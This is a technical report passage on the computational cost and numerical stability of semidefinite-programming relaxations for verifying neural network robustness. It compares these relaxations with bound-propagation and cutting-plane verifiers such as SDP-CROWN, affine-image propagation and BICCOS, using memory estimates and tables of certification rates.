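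The results do not separate the effect of the constraints that a convex program could have included from that of the constraint on the last matrix, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the nonconvex part. Running the layer relaxation with P[m²] = 0 for each always-active neuron would help settle this and would need no recursion.

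## What the extra constraints cost a solver

A tighter program either puts more inequalities on the same matrix or uses a larger matrix. The triangle's line and the product cuts add inequalities, while the negative parts and slack variables in Brown and colleagues' program add rows and columns. Most of the experiments so far used an interior-point solver, which handles these two kinds of growth very differently.

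### One step of an interior-point method

An interior-point method approaches the solution through matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. At each step it solves a system of linear equations to choose its next move. In *How Far Can We Go With Primal–Dual Interior Point Methods for SDP?*, Borchers and Young work out how much computation a step takes from the order N of the matrix and the number m of constraints. Inequalities count towards m, because the solver turns each one into an equation with its own slack variable.

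The linear system has one row and one column per constraint. Nearly all its entries are usually nonzero, and Zhang (2017) notes that this is so even when the constraints themselves are sparse. Factorising the system takes time proportional to m³, while the work on the matrix P itself takes time proportional to N³. Borchers and Young's solver, CSDP, needs about

8(m² + 11N²) bytes.

The number of steps grows very slowly with the size of the problem, so the total solving time depends largely on the time per step. In tests on one processor, tripling the number of constraints m from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the factorisation time from 15.6 to 427 seconds, a 27-fold increase consistent with growth proportional to m³. The test problem with the most constraints, 56,321, took 24 GB of memory and nearly 35 hours on four processors of a machine from the early 2000s.

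For two adjacent layers of n neurons each, Lan and colleagues derive a full set of 5n² − 2n product cuts, or 49,800 for n = 100. The matrix has order 201, so the N² term is negligible, and storing the system takes about 20 GB. With 1,024 neurons in each layer, there are about 5.2 million cuts, and storing the system takes 220 TB. This case has 93 times as many constraints as Borchers and Young's largest, and the factorisation would take about 800,000 times as long.

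Enlarging the matrix alone takes much less computation and memory than adding many inequalities. For two layers of 100, splitting each input and each neuron into positive and negative parts and giving each input two slack variables raises the order of the matrix from 201 to 601. The work on the matrix grows 27-fold, but CSDP's storage for it grows only from 4 MB to 32 MB. The doubly nonnegative relaxation needs far more memory because all 180,901 distinct entries of the larger matrix must be nonnegative, and each of these conditions is an inequality. Its linear system takes about 260 GB.

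### Primal form and dual form

These estimates assume that the solver receives the program in primal form, where the matrix is the unknown and the constraints are equations on its entries. In dual form, the unknowns are free numbers y, and a matrix that depends linearly on y must be positive semidefinite. The linear system then has one row per unknown, so an extra inequality doesn't enlarge it.

Any relaxation in this report can take either form. In the dual form, the entries of P are the unknowns. For two layers of 100, P has 20,301 distinct entries, one of which is fixed at 1, so the system has 20,300 rows. It takes 3.3 GB regardless of the number of cuts. The table compares the two forms.

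| Program for two layers of 100 | Order of P | Constraints | Primal form | Dual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relaxation | 201 | 400 | 5 MB | 3.3 GB |
| With the triangle's line | 201 | 500 | 6 MB | 3.3 GB |
| With 20% of the input–output cuts as well | 201 | 6,500 | 340 MB | 3.3 GB |
| With all 49,800 cuts | 201 | 50,300 | 20 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Doubly nonnegative, extra variables substituted out | 201 | about 80,000 | 51 GB | 3.3 GB |
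| Doubly nonnegative, extra variables in P | 601 | about 181,000 | 260 GB | 260 GB |

The primal form is smaller than the dual until the constraints outnumber the entries of P. With the full set of cuts, the dual form needs a sixth of the primal's memory and about a fifteenth of its factorisation time. For the doubly nonnegative relaxation, substituting out the negative parts and slacks saves more, because it keeps the matrix at order 201.

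Modelling software often chooses between the primal and dual forms without telling the user. Lan and colleagues wrote their programs in YALMIP, a toolbox that assumes the dual form. According to YALMIP's *Automatic dualization*, the solver's effort depends mainly on the number of equations in the primal form, or variables in the dual form, and on the size of the matrices. YALMIP's *dualize* warns that a model written in primal form becomes "very inefficient" when read as a dual one, and provides a command to convert it. JuMP, a modelling language for Julia, can cause the opposite problem by default. According to JuMP's *Dualization*, JuMP's reformulation adds slack variables and constraints, so solving the dual instead can be much faster.

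Both forms need a lot of memory for the first layer of an image classifier. For 784 pixels and 100 neurons, the full set has 868,872 cuts, including 613,872 on pairs of pixels. The primal system would take 6 TB. The dual system would take 1.2 TB, since the matrix has 392,055 distinct entries. Lan and colleagues' machine had 128 GB, so they presumably did not solve that layer in dual form. Their algorithm drops the cuts on pairs of pixels and pairs of outputs, which leaves 235,200 cuts and 443 GB in primal form. Using only 20% of these cuts reduces the system to 18 GB. Memory as well as time therefore limits the fraction of cuts that can be used on such a network.

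Their largest networks, with 1,024 neurons in each layer, depend on pruning. By the same arithmetic, 20% of the input–output cuts for one pair of layers would need 3.1 TB in dense storage. The cuts fit into 128 GB only if the solver drops enough inactive neurons to leave about 460 or fewer per layer.

Deeper networks are less of a problem for the solver than wider ones. In the layer relaxation, a cut on the first matrix and a cut on the fourth share no entries, so the system has a zero wherever their row and column meet. A solver that exploits these zeros does not need memory proportional to the square of the total number of cuts. Zhang (2023), in *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth*, shows that splitting a matrix into smaller blocks, as the layer relaxation does, sometimes reduces the time per step from at least N³ to an amount proportional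 to m + N. This requires the largest block to stay small as the problem grows, which it does when a network gets deeper but not wider. This sparsity may be one reason the product cuts raised the measured solver time on the 6×100 and 9×100 networks much less than m³ scaling would imply.

### Deep networks leave the solver little room

Besides enough memory, an interior-point method needs a strictly feasible point, a matrix that satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. If both the primal and the dual problem have such points, their optimal values are equal, and the solver can stop when the two values meet. Otherwise, a gap may remain between them, and the solver may fail or return a wrong value.

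*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda and colleagues, shows that the basic relaxation runs into this problem as networks get deeper. To measure the room available, they look for the feasible matrix with the largest minimum eigenvalue. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with the images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. They ran the solver in 512-bit arithmetic on 50 test problems per dataset at each depth.

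On MNIST, this eigenvalue averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, shrinking 12- to 23-fold with every two layers added. From ten layers on, the average was slightly negative, which Ueda and colleagues attribute to numerical error. The solver finished 98% of the MNIST problems at eight layers, 18% at ten, 2% at twelve and none at sixteen. Ueda and colleagues also tested networks from earlier verification studies, with two to nine layers of 100 neurons, and found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero in all of them. That test used one problem per network and ordinary precision, so it can't distinguish a very small eigenvalue from zero.

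One of the two explanations Ueda and colleagues give is a theorem that the smallest eigenvalue is at most (1 + T)‖w‖², where w holds a neuron's weights and bias, and T is an upper limit on the sum of squares in the layer before it. A single neuron with tiny weights can therefore force the smallest eigenvalue to be small. The theorem explains little about the effect of depth, because T usually grows from layer to layer, which weakens the limit. Depth matters in this theorem only because a deeper network has more neurons, any of which might have tiny weights.

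The other explanation is that some neurons never fire. If a neuron's computed upper bound is zero, the squared bound forces P[z²] = 0, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue. Ueda and colleagues remove these neurons in advance, but they point out that no fast method finds all of them, and conclude that missing one can leave the program with no strictly feasible point.

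This conclusion does not follow, because a missed neuron has a positive upper bound in the program, so the relaxation lets its output vary. Suppose the pre-activation is −1 or −3 with equal probability and the computed upper bound is 0.5. Let z be 0.0573 in the first scenario and −0.0203 in the second. Then P[z] = 0.0185 and P[z²] = P[za] = 0.0018, which satisfies the ReLU constraints and the squared bound with P[z²] above zero. Repeating the construction layer by layer, with a little independent noise in each neuron, gives a strictly feasible matrix at any depth, provided each remaining neuron has a positive upper bound and a pre-activation that varies. The basic relaxation therefore keeps its interior in exact arithmetic, but the interior becomes too thin for a solver to use. The measured eigenvalues fit this account, since they shrink steadily instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

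Ueda and colleagues removed the constraints one group at a time to find which were responsible. The ReLU equation and the squared bounds on hidden layers mattered most. At eight layers, removing the hidden bounds raised the average eigenvalue about fourfold, but removing the ReLU equation barely changed it.

They then tried five remedies:

- allowing the ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01;
- replacing the ReLU equation with an inequality based on the leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope below zero;
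- rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix;
- rescaling the network's weights;
- dropping the squared bounds on hidden layers.

The test used full-size MNIST images, 50 problems at each depth, and an ordinary-precision solver. A problem counted as solved if its primal and dual values came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Layers | Basic relaxation | Layer relaxation | Leaky ReLU | Either rescaling | Error of 0.01 | No hidden bounds |
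|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 82 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 66 |

The layer relaxation, which includes the triangle's line, fails earlier than the basic one. One likely reason is that it represents z = a for an always-active neuron as two opposing inequalities, which leave no room between them. A program should use a single equation instead. Ueda and colleagues did not test product cuts.

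Dropping the hidden bounds solved the most problems, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that these bounds are harmful and barely tighten the relaxation. They base the second claim on an average over problems that every method solved. That set includes at most one problem in 50 at ten layers and none beyond ten, so the average is not evidence about the depths where dropping the bounds helps. The average also comes from networks with 20 neurons per layer, and on a larger network Raghunathan and colleagues lost most of their certificates without these bounds. It is safer to keep the bounds and solve again without them only when the solver fails.

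When a semidefinite program has no interior, a standard remedy is facial reduction, which replaces the program with an equivalent one on a smaller matrix. Ueda and colleagues decided against it because it requires solving further semidefinite programs, which may also be unstable. Brown and colleagues' program does not need those extra solves. Its squared equations force zero eigenvalues, but the equations are known in advance, so substituting out the extra variables removes those eigenvalues.

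An inaccurate solve can still yield a sound certificate. The multipliers leave a residual quadratic that should be nonnegative everywhere. If its matrix has smallest eigenvalue −δ, the bound remains valid after subtracting δ times the largest possible value of 1 plus the sum of squares of all neuron values. The interval bounds give that largest value. This correction matters for MOSEK, which solved many of the programs in the earlier sections, because Ueda and colleagues saw it violate equations by about 10⁻⁶ and its settings allow slightly negative eigenvalues.

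### Neuron coupling without a matrix

Bound propagation avoids the linear system. It builds a linear lower bound on the network's output one layer at a time and improves the bound's parameters by gradient steps on a GPU. Any allowed parameters give a valid bound, so the method needs neither a feasible set with an interior nor an accurate optimum. Its weakness is that it usually treats each neuron separately.

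*SDP-CROWN* adds some coupling between neurons when the input region is a ball, containing every input within Euclidean distance ρ of x̄. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For example, suppose the function is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and the ball has radius 1 around zero. On the box from −1 to 1, each ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2, so the sum is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. This bound reaches 1.707 over the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope but lowers the constant from 1 to 1/√2, which gives 1.414, the true maximum. With n neurons, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

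The improvement comes from a single condition, that the squared distances from the centre sum to at most ρ². The method derives the new constant from the dual of a small semidefinite program, where this condition's one multiplier is the extra parameter per layer.

The tests used 200 images per network and one GPU. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. Attacks on the network set an upper limit of 72.5%. β-CROWN certified 5% and took 289 seconds per image. But all the networks were retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast their outputs can change. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers certified 47.5% on the same network in about a second, so the training accounts for much of the result.

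Only one network, an MNIST classifier, was small enough for a full semidefinite program. The program certified 53% of images, against 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took 0.3 hours per image to SDP-CROWN's 2.5 seconds. The 53% may be too high. The 2025 paper's attack put the upper limit on correct certificates at 54% of images, but in 2026 the same group reported a limit of 50.5% for the same network and radius. The certified fractions of SDP-CROWN and two other methods match exactly across the two papers, which suggests that both used the same 200 images. If so, at least five of the full program's certificates are wrong.

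Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that the original SDP-CROWN certifies only 9% to 42% of inputs on networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix usually gives a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a second ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. The second ellipsoid can be far too wide in directions where the tilted one is narrow.

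The new method keeps the weight matrix in the description of the region. Treating it exactly would require a dense matrix, with one row per layer input, to be positive semidefinite. Chiu and colleagues instead impose a stronger condition that takes less computation to check: after a rescaling that the method also optimises, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a convolutional layer, most of those other entries are zero because two inputs interact only if they fall within the same window.

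### Cutting planes in bound propagation

The other approach adds linear cuts to the bound-propagation program. Each cut adds one multiplier, which the gradient steps improve along with the others. A cut's memory use is proportional to its number of nonzero coefficients, so tens of thousands of cuts take a few megabytes, while a dense system takes 20 GB.

These cuts come from a mixed-integer program, which gives each neuron an indicator d equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. With bounds l and u, d satisfies z ≤ ud and z ≤ a − l(1 − d). Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. A cut that involves the indicators of several neurons can rule out combinations that this relaxation allows, such as two neurons both being active when no input activates both.

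GCP-CROWN (2022) extended β-CROWN to handle such cuts, which it takes from a mixed-integer solver. Zhou and colleagues introduced BICCOS, which also derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification With Branch-and-Bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024). When the search proves the network safe for one combination of active and inactive neurons, a cut can exclude that combination from the rest of the search. Unlike the cuts in the earlier sections, this one may exclude true runs of the network, but only runs already proved safe.

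The table shows Chiu and colleagues' 2026 results for four networks, with the average time per image. It includes their own method with and without branch and bound. On the small MNIST classifier, GCP-CROWN certified 41% of images at 173 seconds per image, and BICCOS certified 38% at 198 seconds. Both certified more images than SDP-CROWN. On the 65,000-neuron network, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each certified 6%.

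| Network and ball radius | Attack fails | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branching | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier, 1.0 | 50.5% | 32.5% (2 s) | 44% (2 s) | 49.5% (8 s) | 40.5% (58 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (8 s) | 70.5% (14 s) | 6% (140 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 3.5% (147 s) |
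| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 13.5% (123 s) |

The first two networks have a small Lipschitz constant. The other two, trained without a limit on this constant, gain the most from keeping the weight matrix.

The table is a poor test of cutting planes. BICCOS uses linear bounds built for boxes, but all the regions here are balls. *SDP-CROWN* added the ball to the mixed-integer program so that the cuts would account for it, but Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because, they said, it cannot generate proper cuts for balls. They also stopped each branch-and-bound run after 150 seconds. The times are not comparable between the two papers, since SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the largest network in the 2025 paper and 39 in the 2026 one.

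These results also do not show how either route compares with the semidefinite programs with product cuts. Lan and colleagues tested perturbations within boxes, using 100 images and a 12-core processor, and their networks had no limit on the Lipschitz constant. A ball's radius has no equivalent box radius, because on a 784-pixel image a ball of radius 1 contains the box of radius 1/28, or about 0.036, and fits inside the box of radius 1. The earlier comparison of product cuts with β-CROWN on the 6×100 and 9×100 networks is fairer.
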